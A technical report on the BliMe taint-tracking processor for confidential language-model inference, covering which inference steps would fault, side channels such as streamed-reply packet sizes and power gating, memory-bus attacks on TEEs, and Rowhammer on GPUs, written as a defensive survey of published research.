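Constantine finds secrets by running a program on sample inputs, so it can miss a violation on a path that the samples don't reach. *Compiler-Based Approach to Enhance BliMe Hardware Usability* (Duan, 2023) combined automatic rewriting with analysis that doesn't depend on samples. Duan's tool expands table reads, removes branches and makes choices without branching. In tests on OISA's programs and the cryptography library WolfSSL, it rewrote several kinds of code, but some kinds were too difficult and would need manual changes. The tests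 did not include a full machine-learning framework such as TensorFlow.

### Where a language model uses secrets

ElAtali's group has not published a test of a language model on BliMe, so the last column of this table is inferred from the processor's rules and applies to code written in the usual way.

| Step | What depends on the user's text | Expected result on BliMe |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into tokens | Branches and table addresses | Fault |
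| Embedding lookup | A table address | Fault |
| Attention and other matrix arithmetic | Only the numbers being multiplied and added | Runs |
| Softmax | The numbers, and on some processors the running time | Depends on how the processor divides |
| Choosing the next token | Usually branches | Fault |
| Stopping at the end marker | A branch | Fault |
| Mixture-of-experts routing | Branches or the addresses of weights | Fault |

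The hospital's computer can split the text into tokens before encrypting it, as GIFT requires. The other steps have to run on the server.

### Embedding lookup

A model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. It normally uses the token's ID to pick a row from a table, so the memory address reveals the token. The model also looks up each token it generates before producing the next one. *I Know What You Said* (2025) points out that these lookups expose both the prompt and the answer.

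*Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to hide which row a program reads. The simplest is to read the whole table for every token. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows, so a 256-token prompt needs almost 12.9 million row reads instead of 256. Another way is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which keeps the table in shuffled order and moves rows as the program uses them, so the addresses an observer sees look random whichever rows the program reads. Umar and colleagues found that ORAM made the lookup 40 times slower on average in recommendation models and 200 times slower for a 256-token prompt in a language model.

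Those figures cover only the lookup, which is normally a very small part of the work. The researchers also timed all of GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on an Intel processor inside an SGX trusted execution environment. The table shows the times for one request.

| Method | Reading a 256-token prompt | Each generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 183.7 ms | 37.2 ms |
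| Reading the whole table | 534.7 ms | 57.1 ms |
| Circuit ORAM, the faster of two versions tested | 250.8 ms | 38.6 ms |
| Deep Hash Embedding | 190.0 ms | 38.9 ms |

Deep Hash Embedding, the method the researchers recommend, has no table. It puts the token's ID, *x*, through many hash functions of the form

y = ((a·x + b) mod p) mod m

where *a*, *b*, *p* and *m* are fixed public numbers. It scales the results to between −1 and 1, and a small neural network turns them into the embedding. The program reads the same memory addresses for every token.

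The provider has to retrain the model to use this method. Umar and colleagues had to fine-tune all of GPT-2, not only the new part. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose slightly from 14.6 to 15.0.

They did not test any of these methods on taint-tracking hardware. Reading the whole table should work on BliMe, because the program uses the same public addresses every time. Deep Hash Embedding should also work if the program computes the remainders without a division whose running time varies. ORAM would probably fault because the program computes its addresses from the secret token ID, so they would be tainted even though they look random.

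A provider using BliMe would therefore have to retrain its model or accept slower inference. Reading the whole table made GPT-2 prompts take 2.9 times as long. The slowdown should be smaller for larger models, because the table is a smaller part of them. It holds about one-seventh of the parameters in GPT-2 medium and about one-fifteenth in a model with eight billion parameters, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers.

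ORAM can also protect text while a server splits it into tokens. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a standard ORAM made this step 19.3 times slower and roughly tripled the wait for the first generated token. Their system keeps several shuffled copies of the tables used to split the text, and reshuffles used copies in the background while the GPU reads earlier parts of the prompt. They tested four models on an Nvidia H100 with an Intel confidential virtual machine. For three of them, the wait was about twice as long as normal for 2,000-word prompts but slightly shorter for 100,000-word prompts. The fourth, Gemma-3-4B, stayed 1.4 to 1.9 times slower on long prompts because the GPU read them faster than the processor could reshuffle the tables.

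Lee and colleagues keep some branches that depend on the text, which their threat model allows but BliMe would not. Having the client split the text would be simpler for a BliMe server.

### Attention and softmax

Attention consists mainly of matrix multiplication, which does the same operations whatever the numbers are. Umar and colleagues analysed the other layers of a language model and concluded that their memory accesses and branches don't depend on the user's text either. Some operations depend on the prompt's length, which neither their design nor BliMe hides.

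They count softmax as safe too, but they set aside the possibility that arithmetic instructions take different times for different numbers. Softmax turns a score *zᵢ* into a proportion by dividing:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

On the server, both the numerator and denominator of this fraction would be tainted, so on a processor with variable-time division the programmer would have to replace the division to avoid a fault.

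Some servers save time by skipping calculations that involve values at or near zero, which can also break the rules. *SparSEEty* (2026) reports that serving systems that exploit this sparsity can leak tokens. BliMe would stop a program that decides what to skip by branching on tainted values.

### Choosing a token and stopping

After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The simplest way to choose the next token is to pick the one with the highest score, which is the find-maximum problem again. Umar and colleagues scan all the scores, using an instruction that chooses between two values without branching. This step took less than 0.4% of total generation time.

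Many services instead pick at random from the most likely tokens, which often involves sorting the scores. The sorting program in the linter tests had one forbidden branch, so a provider would need a different sorting method. Lee and colleagues reshuffle tables using a method in which the order of comparisons depends only on the length of the list, but they did not test it for choosing tokens.

The program then has to check whether the chosen token is the marker that ends the answer. GIFT's monitor signals this to the serving program with a recognisable ciphertext. BliMe gives software no way to reveal a single fact about a tainted value, so the program couldn't stop as soon as the marker appeared. It could generate a fixed number of tokens and let the hospital's computer discard everything after the marker. If the limit were 500 tokens and the summary took 120, the server would do about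 four times as much generation work as necessary. The hospital could instead read each token as it arrived and end the request itself, but that would reveal the summary's length to the server.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router computes scores from the text to choose which smaller networks, called experts, process each token. *MoEcho* (2025) showed that an attacker running code on the same processor can work out which experts a model used, and that this threatens users' privacy.

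On BliMe, a mixture-of-experts model's router could compute its scores, but the program couldn't use them to decide which expert to run or which weights to load. It would have to run every expert and mask out the results it didn't need. For a model that normally uses two of its eight experts for each token, this would quadruple the expert computation and remove the reason for having experts. A provider using BliMe would do better with a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

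## Side channels that remain

Even if the provider rewrites its inference code so that it runs to the end on BliMe, an attacker without physical access to the machine may still learn something about the hospital's data by running software on the server or watching the hospital's network traffic. BliMe's security goal explicitly allows one such leak, the length of the data. Others come from hardware features that the prototype lacks, or from signals that ElAtali and colleagues treated as physical. Shi and colleagues exclude all side channels from GIFT and GIFT-CC, arguing that other defences can deal with them.

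The table leaves out leaks through speculation, such as the one Song and colleagues found in BLACKOUT.

| Channel | What it can reveal | BliMe with Dolma | Published defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of inputs and outputs | Size of a prompt or an answer | Allowed by the security goal | Grouping requests by length |
| Packet sizes and timing of streamed replies | Topic of a conversation, which model is running | Covers timing on the server, not length | Padding, batching, dummy packets |
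| Accelerator shortcuts | How many values are zero, which path the chip took | Gemmini has none | Turning them off for tainted data (proposed) |
| Prefetchers that act on data values | Data in memory | The prototype has none | Turning them off for tainted data (required by the design) |
| Power gating | Choice of expert, training-set membership | Blocks the branches behind the known leaks | Holding the unit in one power state |
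| Power readings and clock speed | Cryptographic keys, pixels | Excluded as physical | Turning off Turbo Boost, for one attack |

### Length

An image classifier usually takes pictures of one fixed size, so the size of the hospital's scan reveals almost nothing. The length of a patient's notes reveals more, and so does the length of a language model's answer. In GIFT, the user's computer encrypts each token separately, so the serving program can count the tokens in the notes. The program can also detect where the answer stops, because the ciphertext for the end marker is recognisable.

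The length of an answer can depend on a secret. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier research by Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, who found that the number of tokens a model generates can vary with the language it is translating into or the category it assigns to an input. An observer can estimate this number from the total response time, because generation time grows roughly in proportion to it. If a model wrote one line about healthy patients and a page about sick ones, the length would reveal whether a patient was sick. Generating the same number of tokens for every answer would prevent this.

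Lee and colleagues protect the step that splits text into tokens, but they also leave the prompt's length visible. The length almost entirely determines how many table lookups their system makes, so an observer who counts the lookups learns little beyond the length. They address the length leak by sorting requests into groups of similar size.

An attacker may not need access to the serving program to learn these lengths. *PAGE404* (2026) studied Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which combines a CPU and a GPU and automatically moves blocks of memory between them. Software in one partition of the GPU could measure delays in these moves and use them to identify the language model in another partition and estimate the length of its input and output. The length tests used 20 prompts on a small model, Gemma 3 1B, and assumed that the server handled one request at a time. Commercial servers usually process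 many requests together, which would make each request's lengths harder to separate.

### Streamed replies

A chatbot usually streams its answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the words but not their length:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Here *C* is a small constant. If a server sends one word per packet, a packet containing "pneumonia" is seven bytes longer than one containing "no". The attacker only needs to see the encrypted traffic, which an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network can do. McDonald and Bar Or report that Weiss and colleagues had already used sequences of token lengths to reconstruct plausible versions of a model's replies.

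McDonald and Bar Or tested whether packet sizes and timing also reveal the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with about 11,700 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted replies. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

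They also projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic, the classifier could have caught a fifth of those conversations without a false alarm for the same 17 models. The projection extrapolates from a test of a single topic, so results on real traffic could differ.

Providers can add random padding to each packet, send tokens in batches, or inject dummy packets, but none of these defenses removed the leak. In tests on GPT-4o mini, each lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, from about 98%. Batches of five or more tokens worked much better for most of the other models tested. Dummy packets kept replies fast but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

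Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed protections against the attack by November 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure add text of random length to streamed responses. Microsoft tested Azure's version and no longer considers the attack a practical risk there.

That judgement is plausible even though the classifier still scored 92.9% with the padding in place, because an attack with a score in that range can be weak when the topic is rare. In the main tests, the classifier scored 93.4% against one model, but in the 10,000-to-one projection, about 98% of its flags would have been wrong if it were set to catch a tenth of the target conversations. Microsoft also suggests that worried users choose services that don't stream. The hospital could do this easily, since it doesn't need to watch a summary appear word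 by word.

Other research suggests that the leak is not limited to one topic. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten openly available models on their own server, collected 60,000 encrypted exchanges, and trained a classifier for each model to recognise six types of request, such as summarising or writing code. From the replies alone, the classifiers chose the right type 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They most often confused code with mathematics, because the answers have similar timing.

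A separate classifier was 95.7% accurate at identifying which of the ten models had replied. Rewording the prompts reduced its accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5% in one test, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. In all these tests, the classifier chose from a known list, which is easier than classifying unrestricted traffic.

Confidential inference designs protect data on the server, so they don't automatically hide traffic patterns. GIFT helps by turning every token into a 128-bit block regardless of word length, but the number of blocks and their arrival times stay visible. On BliMe, the time to compute each token can't depend on the text, but an observer can still learn the length of a reply if output stops when the answer ends.

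### Timing from faster inference

Some techniques that speed up inference make its timing more revealing. In speculative decoding, the server produces predictable text faster. McDonald and Bar Or recount that Carlini and Nasr used these timing differences to infer properties of prompts and replies from network traffic. An ordinary implementation of speculative decoding would fault on BliMe, because it branches on tainted data when deciding whether to keep a drafted token. GIFT-CC can run speculative decoding but doesn't hide its timing. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey from May 2026, notes that researchers had not yet systematically studied the side channels of speculative decoding, attention or the KV cache inside trusted execution environments.

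*Mirage* (2026) warns that a server sharing a KV cache between users can't safely hide cache matches in streamed replies by delaying only the first token, because the server keeps generating while it holds that token back. When Mirage detects probing, it instead slows the whole reply to the 97th percentile of the time taken by requests without a cache match, because shorter delays left differences that an attacker could still exploit. GIFT doesn't need this defence against other users, since it never reuses one user's private cache for another.

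### Hardware shortcuts that depend on the data

Gemmini does the same work whatever numbers it receives, but many newer accelerators skip multiplications by zero, which saves a lot of time on matrices that are mostly zeros. Suppose a layer of the classifier outputs 1,000 numbers per scan, of which 600 are zero for one scan and 400 are zero for another. If each nonzero number needs one multiplication, the accelerator does 400 multiplications for the first scan and 600 for the second, and anyone who times it can tell the scans apart. Some accelerators also have on-chip control flow, which lets them choose between sequences of operations based on the data. This leaks information in the same way as a branch in a processor.

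ElAtali and colleagues write that a version of Dolma for such hardware would have to account for every way in which timing depends on data. Making every computation take the longest possible time would needlessly slow computations on public data, so they propose extra logic, which they have not built, to turn off the shortcuts for tainted data only. The hospital's scan would run at the slower speed, and on an accelerator that relies heavily on skipping zeros, the slowdown could be much larger than the 5.6% average they measured on Gemmini.

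Prefetchers raise the same problem in processors. A prefetcher predicts which data a program will need next and loads it into the cache early. Most base their predictions on the pattern of earlier addresses, which is safe on BliMe because those addresses are public. Some also use the values stored in memory. If a value looks like an address, the prefetcher may load the data at that address, which leaves a trace of the value in the cache. This can happen even if the program never uses the value as an address, so data-oblivious code doesn't prevent it.

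ElAtali and colleagues would therefore require a processor to turn off such a prefetcher for tainted data, though it could stay on for other data. BOOM has no such prefetcher, so the prototype's measurements don't include any slowdown from turning it off. GIFT-CC has no equivalent rule, so its server could only rely on the manufacturer or the operating system to turn the prefetcher off.

### Power gating

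Power gating saves energy by cutting power to idle circuits, which makes the first operation after a pause slow because the circuits take time to wake up. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues showed that this delay leaks information from AMX, the matrix unit that Intel builds into recent data-centre processors. They found that the unit has five power states, and that an operation takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is warm and up to 20,000 after a long pause. A program that times the unit can therefore learn whether another program has used it recently, even if the other program runs in a different virtual machine or an SGX enclave.

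The timing can reveal a secret when a program uses AMX only under certain conditions. For example, some models stop early if they are confident of an answer. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an early stop suggests that the input was one of them. Someone with a copy of a patient's scan might therefore learn whether a provider had used it to train its classifier.

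The attacker needed to send queries to the model and run an ordinary program on the same processor core, but did not need to see the model's confidence scores. On a small transformer trained on 784 sentences, the researchers identified training examples with 81% accuracy. In another test, they identified which of two experts a model had used, with 100% accuracy when one expert had at least eight more layers than the other and 69% when the difference was three layers. When it was two, they did no better than guessing. They deliberately built the experts with different depths and describe the results as upper bounds. Because the attacker submitted the queries, these tests measure what leaks about the training data and the model, not about another customer's prompt.

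Kalyanapu and colleagues found code that uses AMX conditionally in several widely used machine-learning libraries. They note that such code is necessary for the leak but not sufficient. A variant of the attack could also read a server's memory over a network, but only at 0.07 bits per second and only if the server had a Spectre weakness.

Several obvious defences don't work. Dummy instructions can make every query take the same total time, but they don't keep the matrix unit awake. According to the *GateBleed* slides by Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, hiding confidence scores, changing the cache and turning off Turbo Boost (which raises the clock speed when power allows) also fail. Intel confirmed the findings. In June 2024, Lenovo released a firmware update that removed the two slowest wake-up stages. According to the slides, this stopped the network attack but not the attacks on AI models,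 because the other stages remain.

Keeping the unit permanently in one power state stops the leak, but it either increases power use by 12% or reduces performance by 35%, depending on the state. An option with less overhead is to switch the unit off whenever the processor changes from one program to another. This increases power use and reduces performance by less than 2% if the processor changes programs fewer than ten times a second.

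BliMe should block the known leaks of this kind when the input is tainted, because stopping early and choosing an expert are both branches on tainted data. Kalyanapu and colleagues also found that the wake-up time doesn't depend on the numbers being multiplied. Code that uses the unit in the same pattern for every input would therefore leak nothing through this delay. The original *GATEBLEED* paper (2025) predicts that other hardware with power management, including the matrix units in GPUs, could have similar leaks. Neither GIFT-CC nor Nvidia's confidential computing would stop a model from choosing its path according to a user's text.

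### Power readings and clock speed

BliMe's list of observable outputs excludes voltage and electromagnetic radiation because ElAtali and colleagues assume that an attacker needs physical access to observe them. This is reasonable for radiation, which an attacker has to measure near the machine, but less convincing for power, because many chips let software read their power use. A chip's power use varies slightly with the values it processes, so power readings can reveal information about the data.

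The PLATYPUS attack used power readings from processors. Kalyanapu and colleagues list it with Hertzbleed as an attack that leaks the contents of registers. Hertzbleed doesn't need power readings, because modern processors adjust their clock speed according to how much power they use, so the values a program processes can change how long it takes to run. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes Hertzbleed as turning a power leak into a remote timing attack on Intel and AMD processors, though the coarse signal makes it hard to exploit.

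These attacks work on data-oblivious code. *Hot Pixels* (2023) recounts that researchers used data-dependent slowdowns on Intel processors to extract keys from constant-time code for SIKE, a key-exchange method, and from code using Intel's built-in encryption instructions. Others stole pixels in the Chrome browser by using the effect of GPU work on the processor's speed. *Hot Pixels* extends this research to GPUs and Arm chips, where it found a trade-off between power, speed and heat.

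Clock speeds that change with the data being processed are a problem for BliMe's timing argument. The processor allows additions on tainted data because every addition takes the same number of clock cycles, but the length of a cycle can vary on a chip that changes its clock speed. The claim that timing a program reveals no more than timing it on an array of zeroes therefore holds only if the clock speed doesn't depend on the data. The BliMe paper discusses frequency and voltage scaling as a way to cause hardware errors, which it also excludes, but its experiments didn't test for this leak.

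*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used standard counters to recognise training runs, and notes that software can read power draw, temperature and clock speed on every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) examined who can access such readings on an A100. An ordinary user's program, with no work of its own on the GPU, could read the whole device's power every 20 milliseconds while another program ran in one partition. In a separate test, a program confined to one small partition could also read the whole GPU's power. These readings average over many operations, so they are much coarser than laboratory probe measurements, but they show that partitioning this GPU did not hide its power use from other customers.

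BliMe's boundary between physical and software-visible signals doesn't hold for power on hardware where software can read power counters or detect power-dependent changes in clock speed. On an ordinary server, an administrator could limit which users can read the counters, but on a BliMe server the operating system may be hostile. Turning off Turbo Boost can help against Hertzbleed, but a hostile operating system might turn it back on. BliMe's definitions suggest a stricter rule, because they count performance counters as visible state, which no secret may influence, and a power counter that software can read is much the same. By that standard, a commercial BliMe chip would have to keep tainted data from affecting both its power counters and its clock speed, and the published design has no mechanism for either.

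## Physical access and hardware faults

BliMe limits what an attacker can learn about the hospital's scan through software. It doesn't protect the scan from a technician who attaches equipment to the server, and it assumes that the hardware has no faults. ElAtali and colleagues put both problems out of scope, assuming that nobody uses physical means to make the chip depart from its specification and that reading a memory address returns the last value written there, including its taint tag.

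ElAtali and colleagues leave protection against attackers with physical access to future work, and Dolma has the same limits. Such attackers can read and write memory directly through the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules. They can also measure power, electromagnetic radiation or temperature far more precisely than software can. Finally, they can inject faults, for example by interfering with the processor's voltage, which could defeat even the security module that vouches for the server.

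### Plaintext on the memory bus

After import, the scan's decrypted pixels and their taint tags are in main memory. Neither the BliMe paper nor ElAtali's thesis describes encrypting main memory, so they would cross the bus in plaintext. An attacker who can read the bus would see the scan, and one who can also write to it could change the tags, because the ban on accessing them applies only to software.

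Confidential virtual machines protect better against physical access because the processor encrypts their memory. According to ElAtali's thesis, such designs usually assume an attacker who can read and change everything on the bus but can't see inside the processor. ElAtali writes that conventional trusted execution environments resist this attacker with authenticated encryption.

The original SGX for PCs had integrity guarantees and protection against replay, in which an attacker puts back an old copy of encrypted data. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that SGX lost both when it moved to the servers that cloud firms now run. The change was meant to raise the amount of memory a processor could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB.

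Server memory encryption is also deterministic. If *m* is the data, *a* its address and *k* a key inside the processor, the ciphertext is

c = Eₖ(a, m)

The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt it but can see when a value repeats, which is the leak that BliMe's engine has to avoid when it exports a diagnosis. SGX on PCs added a number *n* that changed with every write:

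c = Eₖ(a, n, m)

Two writes of the same value then look unrelated. *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel discontinued this version partly because of its performance.

### The 2025 memory-bus attacks

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on server processors that exploit this weakness by placing a small device between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Access needed | Reported cost | Protections affected | Effect on GPU attestation |
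|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | None reported |
| WireTap | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | None reported |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Unprotected GPU work passed Nvidia's check |

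Researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities developed Battering RAM. The Leuven group had shown an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Battering RAM bypassed the newer defences. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, which extracted the key that SGX uses for attestation, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

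The same group then extended WireTap to the newer DDR5 memory in an attack called TEE.fail. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), this attack requires control of the operating system's kernel as well as the device. That is an obstacle for a visitor with physical access, but a provider that owns the server already controls the kernel.

Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could then use the key to sign statements that any program on any computer was running inside SGX or TDX. They could also present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them run a language-model front end and a notebook-hosting tool with no protection while both passed Nvidia's attestation.

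The result doesn't depend on a flaw in the GPU, because the processor's signed statement ties a GPU report to a particular machine and a forged statement breaks that link. A hospital sending patient notes to such a server would see valid signatures from both manufacturers, but the server's owner could read the notes. GIFT-CC runs its monitor in the same kind of confidential virtual machine, so it depends on the same signatures.

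In a separate test on AMD's latest server processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, even though the code was constant-time and the processor had a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. Constant-time code doesn't stop the same value from producing the same ciphertext, and the feature doesn't hide that ciphertext from someone reading the bus.

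### How the manufacturers replied

According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM affected its third-generation Xeon servers, and TEE.fail affects the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. Intel says the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation for the same reason.

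A software update probably couldn't fix the problem. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption engine in current processors through microcode, the low-level instructions a manufacturer can update after sale, and they expect attacks on the bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, treats Battering RAM and TEE.fail as the attacks to defend against and describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic.

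These attacks are evidence against memory encryption as servers now implement it, but they don't show that BliMe is more secure against physical access. The researchers needed these attacks to get around the encryption, and BliMe as published doesn't encrypt memory. BliMe does protect its attestation key better, because the key is built into the separate security module, while SGX and TDX hold theirs in main memory. Reading a BliMe server's memory bus would expose the clients' data on that server, but not the key a server uses to prove it is genuine.

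### When the provider owns the building

ElAtali argues that a defence against physical attacks must take economics into account. A determined attacker with advanced equipment can strip away layers of silicon and watch the circuits inside, but this takes a lot of time and money. Location also matters, because a phone is much easier to get hold of than a server in a guarded warehouse.

The argument is sound for outsiders, since a thief or a rival customer would have to get past the guards, find the right machine among thousands and work on it unnoticed. But the guards now account for nearly all of the difficulty of an attack, because the equipment has become cheap. Earlier work had put the cost of reading a server's memory bus at around $170,000, and Chuang and colleagues did it with second-hand equipment for less than $1,000.

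The provider also employs the data centre's guards. The BliMe paper opens with the risk that a malicious cloud provider might misuse its clients' data, and BliMe stops such a provider from doing this through software, but not through physical access to the machine. Chuang and colleagues find the same gap in current products. Server processors are designed for data centres whose operator provides the physical security, yet many services adopt them so that users don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is, so the operator may be anonymous.

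The hospital's protection against physical tampering depends on who runs the data centre. If the small AI company that wrote the classifier rents servers from a large cloud firm, it never touches the hardware. BliMe's rules then cover the party the hospital distrusts, and the hospital relies on the cloud firm for physical security. If the AI company runs its own data centre, the hospital has to trust it not to tamper with the machines. The damage to its business if an employee spoke out might deter a large company from tampering, but the chip doesn't prevent it.

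One response to the 2025 attacks is to let clients check who operates a machine. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of every processor it owns. The client compares that identifier with the one in the machine's attestation, so an attestation from an attacker's own computer doesn't match. This check takes about five milliseconds. AMD offers cloud firms something similar for its own processors, and Intel has a version that any owner should be able to use.

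The scheme can confirm that the hospital's scan is going to the expected cloud firm, but not that the firm is honest. *TEE Anchor* also excludes attackers with physical access to the firm's own machines from its threat model. The scheme therefore suits a hospital that trusts the cloud firm but not its other customers. A hospital that trusts neither would need a method such as homomorphic encryption.

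### Rowhammer and taint tags

Attackers can cause some hardware faults without physical access. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows of cells packed close together. If a program activates one row repeatedly and rapidly, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This effect is called Rowhammer, and attackers have used it for more than a decade to change data they had no permission to write.

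In BliMe's threat model, ElAtali and colleagues let the attacker control every program on the server, which is all the access that Rowhammer needs, but they assume that memory contents never change without being written. They call this assumption common and reasonable, and treat Rowhammer as a separate problem that needs its own defences.

The assumption is common, but it matters a lot here because the tag separates the hospital's plaintext from hostile software. In the version of BliMe with one-bit tags, a tag that flipped from 1 to 0 would turn a secret into public data. In the eight-bit version, the hospital's tag is 7, or 00000111 in binary. If the last bit flipped, the tag would become 6, and the encryption engine would treat the data as belonging to client 6. The machine-checked proof doesn't cover tag flips, because memory in its model always keeps its tags. The BliMe papers exclude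 this case and don't test it, so it is unknown how hard a flip would be to cause on a finished chip.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

Until 2025, Rowhammer research concerned the main memory of ordinary computers. That year, the GPUHammer attack made a machine-learning model less accurate by flipping bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting codes (ECC), according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

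ECC stores extra check bits beside the data. On these GPUs, earlier analysis suggests one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in the group flips, the hardware repairs it. If two flip, it detects the error but can't repair it. If three or more flip, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that ECC reduces speed by up to 10% and memory capacity by 6%, so some users leave it off. It also showed that with ECC off, Rowhammer could give an attacker control of the whole system, not only of the GPU.

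*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports far more bit flips than earlier attacks produced. Those attacks caused so few that two rarely fell in the same group, so ECC seemed to be enough. On the A6000 with ECC off, Lin, Qu and colleagues counted about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. In small memory samples from four GPU models, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips, most of them on the A5000.

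With ECC on, the A6000 suffered an average of one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. On a cloud service, recovery can take up to 20 minutes. The attack still gained full control of the system, and could exploit some of the errors that ECC had detected. The ECC tests covered only the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three GPUs gave no option to enable ECC.

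The attacker needed no special privileges, but did need to run kernels on the GPU. A customer renting time on a shared GPU can do that, but a chatbot user ordinarily can't. GIFT further limits the attack because its monitor launches only kernels for which developers have prepared a rule.

The four GPUs also have a different type of memory from the ones cloud firms use for confidential inference. They have GDDR6, whereas the H100 and its successors have HBM. Tom's Hardware, reporting on two other attacks from 2026, GeForge and GDDRHammer, says that most of 25 GDDR6 cards tested were vulnerable but cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 were not. According to *GPUBreach*, a security notice from Nvidia suggests that several generations of GPUs may be affected, including Hopper (H100) and Blackwell (B300). These results neither show that an H100 is vulnerable nor give good reason to assume it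 is safe.

Lin and colleagues told Nvidia about their findings in April 2026. Nvidia published a new security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

### Voltage and clock speed

Software can also cause faults inside the processor. Many chips let the operating system lower the voltage or change the clock speed to save power. If the voltage is too low for the speed, signals don't arrive in time and the circuits produce wrong results. ElAtali cites CLKscrew, V0LTpwn and Plundervolt as attacks that work this way, and excludes them along with Rowhammer.

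A wrong result in the circuit that compares taint tags could do the same damage as a flipped tag in memory. BliMe treats the operating system as hostile, so on a finished chip it would matter whether the operating system can change the voltage settings. The VoltPillager attack changes the voltage through hardware and needs physical access, so the risk depends on who owns the building that houses the server.

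### Proposals for protecting the tags

ElAtali sketches several directions for future work but has not built any of them. One is to extend authenticated encryption, which already detects changes to memory made from outside the processor, to protect against software attacks as well. The thesis gives no design or estimate of the overhead. SGX suggests that the overhead could be substantial, since the version with stronger encryption protected only 512 MB and a server for large language models needs hundreds of times as much. Chuang and colleagues also call for research into memory encryption that can cover large memories without giving up the guarantees of the stronger encryption.

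Fault-tolerant circuits keep duplicate copies or repeat calculations to detect wrong results. ElAtali suggests that the duplicate could also act as a "ground truth" against software attacks. Some processors already do something similar with a shadow stack, a protected second copy of a program's return addresses.

Storing memory tags in the spare bits that memory modules set aside for ECC would reduce tag overhead, BliMe's largest source of delay. ElAtali cites two published proposals of this kind, by Sullivan and colleagues and by Lamster and colleagues, but points out that they don't make ECC any more effective against Rowhammer.
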